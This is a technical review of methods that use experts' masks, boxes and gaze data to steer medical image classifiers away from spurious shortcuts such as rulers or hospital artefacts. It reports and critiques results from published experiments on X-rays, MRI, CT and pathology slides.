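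A network can also reduce the summed penalty by becoming less confident while still relying on the ruler. A two-class network that outputs 0.5 for every scan has a penalty of zero. When λ is very large, the cross-entropy has too little influence to prevent this, and Ross and colleagues report that their model then did no better than random guessing. They recommend raising λ until the two terms are similar in size. In most of their experiments that meant a λ of 1,000, and changing it by a factor of ten made little difference. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out scans, the usual method for such settings, is unreliable here because those scans often contain the same shortcut.

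Gradients describe only small changes. A network's output may barely change when a ruler gets slightly brighter but change a lot when the ruler is removed, and the penalty would miss this.

An expert who doesn't know what to mark can let the program mark pixels instead. Ross and colleagues train a model, mark the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train another model that is penalised for relying on them, and repeat. This produces a series of models that use different features, and the expert picks the one whose features make sense. On the digits with grey squares, the second model in the series was as accurate as one trained without the squares.

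### Other ways to use the marks

GradMask penalises a different gradient, the effect of pixels outside the mask on the gap between the tumour score and the healthy score. If these are raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, the gap in the two-feature model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient for the ruler is w₂ whatever the value of p, so the penalty no longer vanishes at p = 0.5. The gradient still measures only the effect of small changes to the input.

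ActDiff, a method that Viviano and colleagues tested, runs each training scan through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the expert's mask blanked out or scrambled. It then penalises the squared difference between the two sets of activations, the numbers that the network computes in its intermediate layers. In the two-feature model with weights (1, 2), the weighted sum is 2.20 with the ruler and 1.04 without it, so the penalty is 1.16², or about 1.35. With weights (2, 0.2), the penalty is about 0.013. But a scan without a ruler produces no difference, however much the network relies on rulers, so the marked scans need to include some that contain the shortcut. A network might also lower the penalty while still using the shortcut, by making all its activations tiny and scaling them up in a later layer. And if the tissue around a tumour is relevant to the diagnosis,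 a tight mask trains the network to ignore that tissue.

CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's method, adds copies of the image with the marked parts altered to the training data and does not change the loss. It works with any type of model, including those without gradients. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading square that Ross and colleagues had added to digits. Accuracy on the test images was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per training image, and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also reached 85%.

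The content that goes into the copies matters. Schramowski and colleagues list random values, a fixed alternative, and content from other images of the same class as options. In the mole clinic, where 450 of the 500 malignant photographs contain rulers, using content from the same class would replace a ruler with another ruler nine times out of ten.

Altered copies can also make a model ignore a feature that is partly relevant. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) shows that in a linear model the copies push the weight of a feature marked as irrelevant towards zero. Suppose that the true risk score of a breast mass is its density plus twice its margin irregularity, and that a mass has a value of 1 for both, giving a score of 3. If an expert marks density as irrelevant, the program makes a copy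 with a density of 0 and keeps the target at 3, although the correct target is now 2. A linear model can fit both examples only by giving density a weight of 0. Michiels and colleagues ask the expert how much each feature contributes and adjust the target accordingly. This corrects the target, but few radiologists could supply that number.

Training on extra copies that show only the part of a scan an expert marked may not help when there is no strong shortcut. Slany and colleagues' program cut out the relevant part of each CT image, resized, rotated and shifted it, and pasted it into an otherwise empty frame. Accuracy was 96.0% with no copies and 95.4%, 94.5% and 96.8% with one, three and five. Nobody had planted a shortcut in these images, and there was little room for improvement. The network needed only 200 different images to match one trained on 14,000, but it did so even without copies,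 so the expert's markings don't explain why it needed so few.

Grad-CAM alignment trains the network to produce a map that resembles the expert's mask. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026) adds 0.1 × (1 − Dice) to the classification loss, where Dice measures the overlap between the map and the mask. This rewards the network for filling the whole mask, even when the useful evidence occupies a small part of it. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the network relies on 30 of them along a spiculated margin, Dice is 60/130, or 0.46. The loss would be lower if the map also covered the uninformative centre. The network can also still use evidence outside the mask, because a Grad-CAM cell over the tumour can contain information about a ruler next to it. The penalty in the leaf experiment has the same weakness,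 because Schramowski and colleagues applied it to the network's last convolutional layer.

In a vision transformer, training can supervise the attention weights directly. The weights that the summary token gives to the patches add up to 1. If the marked tumour covers four of the 196 patches, the target can be 0.25 for each of those four and 0 for the rest, with a penalty when the model's weights differ from these targets. But by the later layers, each patch's representation already contains information from the other patches. The summary token can therefore attend only to tumour patches and still receive information about a ruler elsewhere in the image. A transformer also has many sets of attention weights, and supervising one set does not constrain the others.

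All these methods use the mask as a boundary, so a network can satisfy them while relying on a biopsy clip inside the outlined mass. An expert could discourage this by marking the clip itself as irrelevant in CAIPI, or by drawing a hole in the mask around the clip when using the gradient penalty.

### How precise do the marks have to be?

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared many of these design choices on two large collections of everyday photographs. Each image could contain several kinds of object, marked with boxes. They mainly measured success by the share of a map's positive attribution that fell inside the boxes.

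Rao and colleagues tested four losses. The first generalises Ross and colleagues' penalty, which reduces attribution outside the box. The second, a version of cross-entropy, rewards high attribution inside the box but does not penalise attribution outside it, so a network can satisfy it and still use the background. The L1 loss measures the cell-by-cell difference between the attribution map and the box. The energy loss, which Rao and colleagues introduced, rewards a larger share of attribution inside the box.

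Suppose a box covers four cells and the object fills two of them. A map that highlights only the object and a map that highlights all four cells evenly both have all their attribution inside the box, so the energy loss is the same for both. The L1 loss, however, penalises the object-only map for not highlighting the other two cells. In the experiments, the energy loss gave the best combination of attribution inside the boxes and correct classification. The L1 loss gave the highest IoU with the boxes, as expected, because it rewards filling them.

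This difference also determines how carefully someone has to draw. When the researchers enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results with the energy loss hardly changed, while those with the L1 loss became much worse. Rao and colleagues used exact outlines, available for part of the test set, to check where the attribution fell within the boxes. More of it lay on the object with the energy loss than with the L1 loss, even though the training boxes included background. This suggests that a loose box can be enough if the loss doesn't reward the network for filling it. Wang and colleagues suspect that exact outlines work better than boxes, because their results were stronger on the datasets with outlines. However, those datasets also contained different diseases and types of scan, so the outlines may not be the reason.

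Choosing a layer is mostly a compromise between detail and computing time. A penalty on the input pixels gives detailed maps but requires tracing gradients back through the whole network for every image. Guidance at the final layer improved the maps of all three kinds of network in the study, while guidance at the input worked best for B-cos networks, whose design allows an exact breakdown of each score by pixel. The best guided B-cos network had 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes and an F1 score (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for an ordinary network. Applying the penalty at an intermediate layer of a B-cos network improved the pixel-level maps about as much as applying it at the input, and training was up to twice as fast.

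Only a small share of the training images needed boxes. When 25 photographs, or 1% of the training images in the smaller collection, had boxes, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by as much as 23 percentage points and F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images worked nearly as well as boxes on all of them.

Better maps did not usually bring better classification, though. When the training and test photographs came from the same source, Rao and colleagues mostly saw a trade-off between the two, because the background still helped the model classify the test photographs. They also used a set of bird pictures in which every training image showed water birds on water and land birds on land. With boxes on 1% of the images and the energy loss, accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is only slightly better than guessing between the two possible answers.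 Birds and bicycles are also much easier to box than an early tumour, so we can learn little from the 25 photographs about how many scans a radiologist would have to mark.

### Choosing the scans to mark

If an expert will mark only a small share of the scans, the program has to choose which ones. Slany and colleagues followed the usual practice in active learning and asked the expert about the least certain case, which they defined as the image with the lowest score for its predicted class.

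This strategy can miss the worst errors, because a model that relies on a shortcut is often confident. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, demonstrate this on artificial data, with 100 red points in 25 small clusters surrounded by 941 blue ones. After about ten examples, the model had found a few of the red clusters and confidently labelled the rest of the area blue. Its uncertain points all lay around the clusters it had already found, so the program kept asking for labels there. The model soon did well on those points, and a person who judged it by them would have thought it was good everywhere. Popordanoska and colleagues call this "narrative bias". They propose showing the expert a summary of the model's behaviour over the whole dataset and letting her choose the examples. They tested this only with simulated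 experts, who could usually tell which region had the most errors.

Wang and colleagues combine uncertainty with a check on the attribution map. Each scan in the pool receives a score

S = μH + (1 − μ)D

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is highest when all the diagnoses are equally likely. D is 1 minus the Dice overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the expert's mask, and μ sets the balance between them.

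Suppose there are three possible diagnoses and μ = 0.5. For one scan, the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its map overlaps the mask with a Dice of 0.7. H is 0.90 and D is 0.30, so the score is 0.60. For a second scan, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, but the map misses the tumour completely. H is only 0.23, but D is 1, so the score is 0.62. The second scan therefore ranks first, although it would rank well behind the other on uncertainty alone. If the model's diagnosis for the second scan is correct, this is the "right for the wrong reasons" case that XIL is designed to find.

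Wang and colleagues started with 200 random scans, trained a model with Grad-CAM alignment, and added the 120 scans with the highest scores. They retrained the model, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until they had added four batches, making 680 scans in total. The best value of μ was 0.5 for brain tumour MRI and for one set of chest X-rays, and 0.6 for another set. On the brain scans, the combined score gave higher accuracy than random selection, uncertainty alone or map mismatch alone.

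A practical problem with the method is that the program can compute D only for scans an expert has already marked, so every scan in the pool for these experiments had a mask. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs existing annotations and recommend it for choosing training cases from large annotated collections, but they also claim that it substantially reduces the cost of annotation. It reduces the number of scans used in training, but radiologists still have to draw the masks first. A hospital with unmarked scans could use only the uncertainty half of the score, which can miss confident mistakes.

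## Does training on marked regions improve results on scans?

In the mole clinic example, the border rule is right for 85% of the photographs at both clinics, while the ruler rule is right for 90% at the first and 50% at the second. If an expert marks the ruler as irrelevant, accuracy should fall by five percentage points at the first clinic and rise by 35 at the second. It should stay the same at a clinic where the ruler rule is right 85% of the time. Region supervision, which penalises a model for relying on pixels outside an expert's mask, can therefore look slightly harmful on held-out photographs from the first clinic even when it works as intended.

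### Chest X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Viviano and colleagues tested region supervision with and without a shift between the training and test images. Their experiments are several years old and mainly used chest X-rays, which stand in for tumour scans here. They compared ordinary training with five ways of using masks, including GradMask, ActDiff and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The fourth, adversarial training, adds a second network that is trained to detect from the first network's internal features whether the image was masked, while the first network is trained to prevent this. The fifth and crudest method scrambles the pixels outside the mask in every training image, and the network is then tested on whole images.

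On the synthetic images with crosses, training with masks mostly restored accuracy and corrected the attribution maps. All five methods stopped the network from relying on the box in the corner, although training was erratic with GradMask and the gradient penalty, and neither reached the best performance. Every method except scrambling also moved the attribution maps away from the box. The network trained on scrambled images classified whole images well, but its maps still highlighted the box, even though the box never appeared in its training images.

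In the first test on real images, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. The 5,542 training X-rays came from two sources, the Spanish PadChest collection and the NIH, and 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest. In the 2,770 test images, 90% of such patients came from the NIH, so a network that had learned to recognise the source would be systematically wrong. The mask was a circle that cut off the edges of the image, where the two sources looked different.

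The second test, on pneumonia, used 2,696 training images and 1,348 test images from a single collection. This time the shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in testing 90% had the other. The masks were boxes around the pneumonia. For comparison, the researchers built a version of each dataset in which hospital or view was unrelated to disease.

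The table shows results averaged over ten training runs. To calculate IoU, Viviano and colleagues kept as many of the brightest pixels in a gradient map as there were pixels in the mask, then measured their overlap with the mask.

| Training method | Heart, hospital shortcut: AUC | IoU | Heart, no shortcut: AUC | Pneumonia, view shortcut: AUC | IoU | Pneumonia, no shortcut: AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
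| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Scrambling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The hospital shortcut reduced the ordinary network's AUC from 0.93 to 0.70, and GradMask recovered only 0.04 of that loss. Scrambling recovered 0.07, although its results varied more between runs. Scrambling also made the maps look worse, because they highlighted the patient's shoulder even more than the ordinary network's maps did.

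On pneumonia, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, far below chance. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but the overlap between the network's maps and the boxes fell slightly, and two other attribution methods also showed a lower overlap. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. A radiologist choosing between the ActDiff and GradMask networks by their maps would probably have picked the wrong one.

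When there was no shift, training with masks barely helped and sometimes made results much worse. ActDiff lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63, with large differences between runs. On pneumonia, every method scored below the ordinary network, although GradMask and the gradient penalty lost only 0.01. From the mole clinic example, we would expect a small loss from giving up a shortcut, but here there was no hospital or view shortcut to give up. The methods that lost most probably discarded useful information from outside the mask or made the network harder to train.

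These gains may be larger than a hospital would see in practice, because Viviano and colleagues tuned each method, and decided when to stop training, on validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed. A developer with scans from only one hospital has no such images and might choose settings that preserve the shortcut.

The gradient penalty may have performed poorly partly because it was too weak. On pneumonia, the network trained with it had almost the same AUC and overlap as the ordinary network, as if the penalty had hardly any effect. The researchers tried penalty strengths up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. These values aren't strictly comparable, because the size of the gradients depends on the images and the network.

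ActDiff's results on pneumonia are also odd, because it did better with the view shortcut (0.68) than without it (0.60). A network that had stopped using the view should do about equally well in both cases. Viviano and colleagues tuned the two versions separately with a short automated search, which may explain the difference.

### Why better maps and better accuracy came apart

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a mask restricts a network less than it appears to. A filter that a convolutional network learns from tissue inside the mask can still respond to similar patterns outside it when the network processes a whole scan. This could explain why the network trained on scrambled images highlighted a box it had never been shown.

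None of the methods is guaranteed to remove misleading features inside the mask. For example, the view of a chest X-ray changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders and torso, so even a perfect box around the pneumonia contains clues about the view. These clues have no single location, and Viviano and colleagues doubt that attribution maps can show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

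ActDiff still helped with the view shortcut, perhaps because it acts on the network's internal features. The shoulders and torso are strong clues to the view, and scrambling everything outside the box removes them. ActDiff penalises differences in those features between the original and scrambled images, which could have made the network less sensitive to these clues without making its gradient map any tidier.

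The overlap measure is also rather crude. A network gets a low IoU if it bases a correct diagnosis on one corner of a large box, and it might also get one if it uses the whole image sensibly. But the weak relationship between overlap and accuracy appeared with three attribution methods, so the choice of method probably doesn't fully explain it.

The researchers used small datasets and large shifts, and they say other settings need testing before anyone can conclude that good attribution and good generalisation are unrelated. They also note that methods for controlling attribution without masks might show a closer link.

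### Six methods and an easier shortcut

A shortcut is much easier to remove when it has a fixed location. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods of explanatory interactive learning on the decoy images described earlier, which contain a misleading square in one corner. On handwritten digits, the square reduced test accuracy from 98.8% to 78.9%, and the six methods raised it to between 96.6% and 99.1%.

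On pictures of clothing, accuracy was 89.1% without squares and 58.3% with them. The gradient penalty brought it back to 89.4%, and CAIPI's altered copies brought it to 87.7%. A penalty on the Grad-CAM map raised it to only 78.6%. With HINT, accuracy stayed at 58.2%. HINT was the only method that rewarded attribution in the right place without penalising it elsewhere, so the network could still use the squares as well as the clothing.

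The benchmark also included photographs of skin lesions, where the known shortcut was coloured patches beside the lesion. None of the methods improved on the ordinary network's accuracy of 88.4%. The Grad-CAM penalty left accuracy unchanged, although the share of Grad-CAM attribution on the patches fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. Attribution to the patches also fell when measured with LIME, which was not part of the training, from 63.6% to 34.7%. The network's behaviour had therefore probably changed, but the change did not help it diagnose these photographs.

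One reason may be that the network had other shortcuts. After the researchers penalised the patches, they saw from the maps that the network was using the dark corners of the photographs. Friedrich and colleagues count this discovery as a benefit of the loop, because an expert can now mark the corners too. However, a lower score for one wrong reason doesn't show that the model has started using the right ones. The researchers left the skin images out of their remaining tests because the images seemed to contain further shortcuts.

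A model repaired on the decoy digits can also still look broken, depending on the attribution map. The gradient penalty cut the share of gradient attribution on the square to 0.0%, and accuracy recovered completely. For the same model, Grad-CAM still put 13.3% of its attribution on the square, and LIME put 32.1%. Training against one kind of map mostly improves that kind of map, so a hospital that checks a model with the map used in training will get an overly favourable result.

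Friedrich and colleagues then gave the methods arbitrary masks unrelated to the square. The gradient penalty improved accuracy on the digits by only 3.3 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for correct masks, so most of its benefit depended on the masks being correct. But a method called CDEP, which penalises the estimated contribution of the marked pixels, gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones. Someone who had tested CDEP only with correct masks would have credited the expert for the improvement, even though it hardly depended on the expert's information.

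### Small tumour datasets

Newer experiments on tumours report gains in accuracy from small datasets, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

Wang and colleagues trained networks for few-shot learning, in which a model classifies an image by comparing it with a few labelled examples. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each class, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. "Five-shot" means five examples per class in each training round. Training includes many rounds, so the network sees far more than five images of each class.

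In the brain MRI task, the network had to decide whether swelling, dead tissue, or tissue that brightens with a contrast agent was the dominant component of a tumour. With five examples per class, accuracy was 89.2% without guidance and 92.1% with Grad-CAM alignment. The overlap (IoU) between the maps and the experts' outlines rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Over five repeated runs, accuracy averaged 91.6% with guidance and 89.2% without, a difference that Wang and colleagues report as only just statistically significant.

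The gain on one set of chest X-rays was much larger. The network had to distinguish a nodule or mass from scarring and from other cloudy areas in the lung. Guidance raised five-shot accuracy from 56.2% to 76.1%. The F1 score for nodules and masses, the category closest to tumour detection, rose from 51% to 75%. On a set of COVID-19 X-rays, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.1%.

These gains depended heavily on the number of examples. With one example per class, guidance slightly lowered accuracy on both X-ray sets. With three, it raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and lowered it by 1.7 on the second. The reported results are also inconsistent, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain. For the guided network on the first X-ray set with three examples per class, the main comparison gives a best accuracy of 56.5%, but the experiment on penalty strength gives 73.3%.

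Wang and colleagues also ran a control similar to the arbitrary masks, randomly shuffling the Grad-CAM maps before comparing them with the experts' marks. On the brain scans, accuracy fell to 84.2%, below the unguided network, which suggests that the experts' information mattered. But on the first set of X-rays, the shuffled version reached 60.4%, about four points above the unguided network, so part of the 20-point gain may come merely from having an extra term in the loss.

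When extended to 600 breast ultrasound images, the method reached 87.6% accuracy. But the paper gives no accuracy for an unguided network on these images, so the result shows only that the method can work on ultrasound. None of these results comes from an outside hospital.

An even smaller study, *Doctor-in-the-Loop* (Caragliano, Ruffini and colleagues, 2025), used CT scans of 64 patients with lung cancer from one hospital in Rome. The network had to predict from a scan taken before treatment whether chemotherapy and radiation would leave no more than 10% living tumour cells. This is harder than detecting a tumour, and radiologists don't normally expect to do it by eye.

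Training had three stages. The network first learned from the whole scan. The second stage added a penalty for differences between the network's Grad-CAM map and an outline of the lungs, and the third replaced the lung outline with an outline of the tumour and a margin around it. The AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.60 and then to 0.63, and the Dice overlap between the map and the tumour outline rose from 0.12 to 0.50.

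The AUC is very imprecise because the study had so few patients. Caragliano and colleagues divided the data into five parts and tested on one part at a time, so each test had about 13 patients, of whom three or four responded to treatment. The AUC's standard error was 0.09 for the first stage and 0.07 for the last. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 73.3%, but a program that predicted "no response" for everyone would have scored about the same, because 73% of the patients did not respond. However, the guided network identified 47% of the responders, whereas that program would have missed them all.

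The order of the stages seemed to matter as much as the outlines. The AUC was only 0.48 when the researchers used the tumour outlines from the start, and also when they kept the stages but replaced the map penalty with masked images. They take this as evidence that a network should narrow its focus gradually, as a physician does. But they did not test a network trained in three stages on whole scans without outlines, so some of the improvement could come from longer training.

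A fourth stage with a tighter outline made the predictions worse. Caragliano and colleagues suggest that the margin around the tumour contains relevant information. If so, a looser outline would guide the model better than one that fits the tumour perfectly, at least for predicting response to treatment.

Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea in *DWARF*. Medical professionals give feedback on the network's attention maps for each disease, and repeated cycles of training refine both the maps and the diagnoses. Luo and colleagues report significant improvements in interpretability and diagnostic accuracy on several medical imaging datasets.

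### Larger datasets

With more data, the maps have improved but the diagnoses have changed little. Liang, Cazier and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Classification and Tumor Localization of Combined Hepatocellular-Cholangiocarcinoma*, trained a network to distinguish two kinds of liver cancer and a third that combines them. They used 913 microscope slides of tissue, which differ from scans but also require finding small relevant areas in a very large image. The program cuts each slide into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each one contributes to the diagnosis.

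The guidance in this study came from another model. Liang and colleagues first trained a network on the two pure cancers, then penalised the three-class network when its attention weights differed from the first network's. They used pathologists' outlines only to score the attention maps. On slides of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, average attention inside the tumour was 1.75 times as high as outside it without this supervision and 6.5 times as high with it. In six of 30 slides, the unsupervised network's attention was higher outside the tumour, and supervision corrected this in all six.

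On 183 evaluation slides, the average F1 score over the three classes fell from 0.880 to 0.872. The decline came from pure cholangiocarcinoma, where the network recognised 88.4% of cases, down from 91.5%. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between classification and localisation. Because the difference is so small and they give no measure of how much the score varied between runs, I would read it as no gain in accuracy, and hardly as evidence of harm.

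Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale, though not for tumours. They used 21,744 head CT scans labelled for bleeding, 7,279 chest scans labelled for blood clots in the lungs, and 4,711 abdominal scans labelled for injuries. Each scan is a stack of slices, and the network learns an attention weight for every slice from a single label for the whole scan. The guidance came from the general assumption that disease usually occupies neighbouring slices, not from an expert's marks. To apply it, the researchers penalised attention weights that did not form a bell-shaped curve along the stack.

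Localisation here is the probability that a slice with disease gets more attention than a slice without it. For a standard attention network, guidance raised this from 0.74 to 0.87 on head scans and from 0.56 to 0.87 on chest scans. The AUC for diagnosing the whole scan rose only slightly, from 0.919 to 0.925 on head scans and from 0.664 to 0.678 on chest scans. A fixed curve centred on the middle slice, which ignores the content of the scan, scored 0.85 for localisation on the head scans. Attention in the right place can therefore come from knowing where disease usually is, without any evidence from the patient.

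Harvey and colleagues also estimated how much perfect location information could help. They used radiologists' slice labels to select the relevant slices, even in the test scans, and trained a simple classifier on them. On head scans the AUC was 0.927, only 0.008 above the standard attention network. On chest scans it was 0.700, a gain of 0.036. The gain on abdominal scans was larger, from 0.639 to 0.776, but the researchers suspect this estimate is too high because some of the scans do not cover every organ. These estimates apply to one type of model with a fixed image encoder. They also concern whole slices, so an outline within a slice might add more.

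Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Sybil on low-dose CT scans from the American National Lung Screening Trial to estimate a person's future risk of lung cancer. Radiologists had drawn boxes around suspicious lesions in some of the training scans, and the training encouraged the model's attention weights to fall inside them. For cancer within one year, the AUC was 0.92 on held-out scans from the trial, 0.86 at a hospital in Boston and 0.94 at one in Taiwan. A model trained with boxes can therefore work well at other hospitals, but these scores don't show how much of the performance comes from the boxes and how much from the thousands of other scans.

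### Data size, type of shortcut and shift

The amount of data explains some of the differences between these results. A network trained on few scans can fit accidental patterns anywhere in the image, and a mask rules out many of them. The unguided network in the Rome study performed close to chance, so it had a lot of room to improve. The liver network was already accurate, and it started from image features that another model had learned from a large collection of slides.

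But guidance doesn't always help more when there is less data. In Wang and colleagues' X-ray experiments, it helped most with five examples per class and not at all with one. They note that Grad-CAM can be noisy when examples are scarce, and a penalty on a noisy map may do little to guide the network.

A mask can only exclude a shortcut that is confined to part of the image, so the type of shortcut matters. Masking recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on the digits, where the squares were small, separate from the digit and always in a corner. The circular mask recovered little of the accuracy lost to differences between hospitals, which were spread more widely. For a tumour model, a ruler or a metal token is more like the square, while a scanner's image characteristics are more like the differences between hospitals.

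If a shortcut works as well in the test scans as in the training scans, giving it up can't by itself raise accuracy, so the test can't detect the benefit of doing so. The gains in the brain, chest and lung cancer experiments must therefore have another cause, such as less fitting to accidental patterns, and they are little evidence of how the models would perform at a hospital where the shortcut fails. Liang and colleagues included 66 slides from an outside collection, but none of these showed the combined cancer. They also report only a single score for all 183 slides, which could hide a difference on the outside slides.

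## Can an expert's gaze and search behaviour guide a model?

A radiologist's gaze can mark the relevant regions of a scan without anyone drawing a mask. In 2019, Stember and colleagues tried this on meningiomas, tumours that grow from the membranes around the brain. In *Eye Tracking for Deep Learning Segmentation Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, they trained a segmentation network on outlines made with eye tracking instead of by hand. Newer projects also use where else the radiologist looked, including places she checked and dismissed, and sometimes the order in which she checked them.

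### From eye movements to training data

An eye tracker uses a camera near the screen to estimate, many times a second, where someone is looking. Eyes move in quick jumps with pauses between them. Software groups the samples from each pause into a fixation and usually discards the jumps. Suppose a tracker takes 60 samples a second, and a radiologist looks at a lung nodule for half a second, at a rib for a quarter of a second, and at the nodule again for half a second. The tracker records 30, 15 and 30 samples. In a heatmap, the nodule gets 80% of the attention and the rib 20%. A path keeps the fixations in order, so it also shows that she returned to the nodule after looking at the rib.

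Raw gaze can show roughly where a small lesion is, but not its outline. *GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) recorded 13 readers as they searched whole-body scans for tumours and pressed a key to select each one. In the quarter-second before the key press, the recorded gaze was on average 1.18 degrees from the tumour's centre, or about 1.2 cm on a screen 60 cm away. The last gaze point lay on the tumour only 6.1% of the time. The researchers trained a model to correct this point using the image and the preceding gaze samples. The corrected point was closer to the tumour in 75% of cases, but landed on it in only 18.1%.

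A heatmap of a whole reading also doesn't show which finding the radiologist was considering at each moment. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, used recordings of radiologists dictating reports while an eye tracker ran. For each abnormality mentioned, the researchers took the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds, because earlier analysis had found roughly that delay between looking and speaking.

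Researchers can use these records in three ways. They can use gaze as a training target, either by training the model to predict the heatmap or path, or by adding a penalty to the loss that pushes the model's own map towards the radiologist's. They can give the network gaze as an extra input alongside the scan. Or they can leave a trained model unchanged and give it viewing positions as a hint when it reads a new image. Only the first method produces a model that works without a human reader. The other two need new gaze data for each scan, so their scores measure the reader and the model together.

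### Gaze as an extra input

The 346 scans in GazeXPErT came from patients with lymphoma, lung cancer or melanoma. Each combined PET, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive sugar that many tumours absorb strongly, with CT, which shows the anatomy. One of six trainees and one of seven specialists read each scan, scrolling through it and switching between PET and CT as they would in a clinic.

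Wu, Beckmann and colleagues then trained nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network, with and without gaze data. The version with gaze received a three-dimensional grid that counted both readers' gaze samples at each position and ignored their order. Its average Dice score was 0.6819, against 0.6008 without gaze. The share of reference tumours that the network found rose from 77.4% to 85.7%, and the share of its marks that were correct rose from 50.6% to 66.5%. That works out to about 43 false marks per 100 tumours with gaze and 76 without.

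The readers spent less than 8% of their time looking at tumours. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues say this fits the idea that the search through the rest of the body also contains useful information. But tumours usually fill a very small part of the body, so even a small share of the time can make them stand out. If they take up 0.5% of the volume and 5% of the viewing time, each cubic centimetre of tumour gets about ten times as much gaze as one elsewhere. Training the network only on gaze outside the tumours would show whether the search itself helps.

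The comparison also has a more basic problem, because the gaze grid partly records the act of labelling. When a reader pressed the key, the program proposed the bright spot nearest to her last gaze point, and she accepted, rejected or resized it. Accepted spots became the reference labels for training and testing. The researchers call their result a feasibility signal rather than strong evidence, because the same kind of reader produced the gaze and the labels and may have brought the same perceptual biases to both.

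The public scans came with tumour outlines from a different team, and testing against those would be stricter. Even then, the network would use gaze data from two people who had already searched the scan, so its score would not show how many tumours it could find in a scan that no one had searched yet.

Gaze could still be useful while a radiologist works. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues trained another model to tell whether a reader is committing to a lesion or just searching near other bright spots. It had an AUC of 0.747 and an accuracy of 67.5%. A better version could start a measuring tool when the radiologist settles on a tumour, without affecting how she searches.

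### Learning to predict where radiologists look

A network can also learn to produce its own heatmap and then use it for the diagnosis. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, built such a network for chest X-rays, which stand in for tumour scans here. The first part learns from radiologists' gaze or mouse movements to predict a heatmap for a new image. The second part divides the image into small regions and links each region to its nearest neighbours, so that they can exchange information. "Nearest" depends on the predicted heatmap as well as on appearance:

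distance = difference in image features + 2 × difference in predicted attention

Both differences run from 0 to 1. Suppose the features of a patch of diseased lung differ by 0.2 from those of a background patch and by 0.4 from those of another diseased patch. The network would link the first diseased patch to the background if it used appearance alone. If the attention differences are 0.6 and 0.1, the distances become 1.4 and 0.6, and the network links the two diseased patches instead.

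Wu, Chen and colleagues compared this predicted attention with random attention, with the radiologists' own, and with the sum of the predicted and the radiologists' attention:

| Attention given to the classifier | Accuracy, pneumothorax | Accuracy, tuberculosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 82.40% | 90.85% |
| Radiologists' own | 86.00% | 91.32% |
| Predicted by the model | 88.40% | 92.41% |
| Predicted and radiologists' own | 88.80% | 92.64% |

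The predicted attention gave better results than the radiologists' own on both datasets. The researchers think this is because individual radiologists sometimes look at harmless structures that seem suspicious, or miss part of the disease, while the model's attention is more consistent. This is plausible, since a model trained on many readings can average out the quirks of each one. The heatmap may also contain diagnostic information that the gaze records lack, because the part of the network that predicts attention also learns to predict the diagnosis.

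The differences are also small. The pneumothorax accuracies are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test set of 250 images. If so, using the model's attention instead of the radiologists' classified six more images correctly, and combining the two gained one more. The full gaze-trained network had an AUC of 0.8612 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.8613 for an ordinary ResNet101 trained on labels alone. It was therefore more accurate at its threshold but no better at ranking patients. The tuberculosis comparison is harder to interpret because Wu, Chen and colleagues describe mouse records for the 1,000 training images but not for the 2,200 test images.

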